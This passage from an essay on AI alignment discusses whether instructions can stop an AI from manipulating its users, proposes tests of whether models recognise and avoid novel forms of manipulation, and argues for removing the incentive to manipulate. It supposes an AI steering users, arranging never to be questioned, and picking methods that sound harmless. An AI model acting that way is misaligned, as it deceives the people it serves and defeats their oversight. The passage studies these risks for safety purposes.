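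One commenter on his post thinks instructions would be an adequate safeguard. You could tell the AI not to influence you in any way you would consider manipulation, and to report anything borderline. If it said it liked pink ponies and meant to emphasise them whenever it described possible futures, you could tell it to stop. Another commenter replied that such a system might make sure you never asked, or choose methods that sounded harmless when honestly described. The first commenter answered that a system that wanted to follow instructions more than it wanted ponies wouldn't look for such tricks. That seems correct, but it means the safeguard works only if training has already given the system the right priorities.

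Developers can test some of this now. They could invent forms of influence that appear nowhere in a model's training text, ask the model which ones are manipulative, and compare its answers with those of people who have had time to study the cases. Some of these people should never have used the system, because using it might gradually change what people consider manipulative. Developers could then give the model a goal that one of these forms of influence would serve, and see whether the model uses it.

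These tests need judges who can understand how an influence works. If a superintelligence found a form of influence too complicated for anyone to follow, people couldn't tell whether the system had classified it correctly. Designers therefore have a reason to remove the incentive to manipulate as well as teach the system the concept, because removing the incentive doesn't depend on recognising each form of influence, although it does nothing about side effects.
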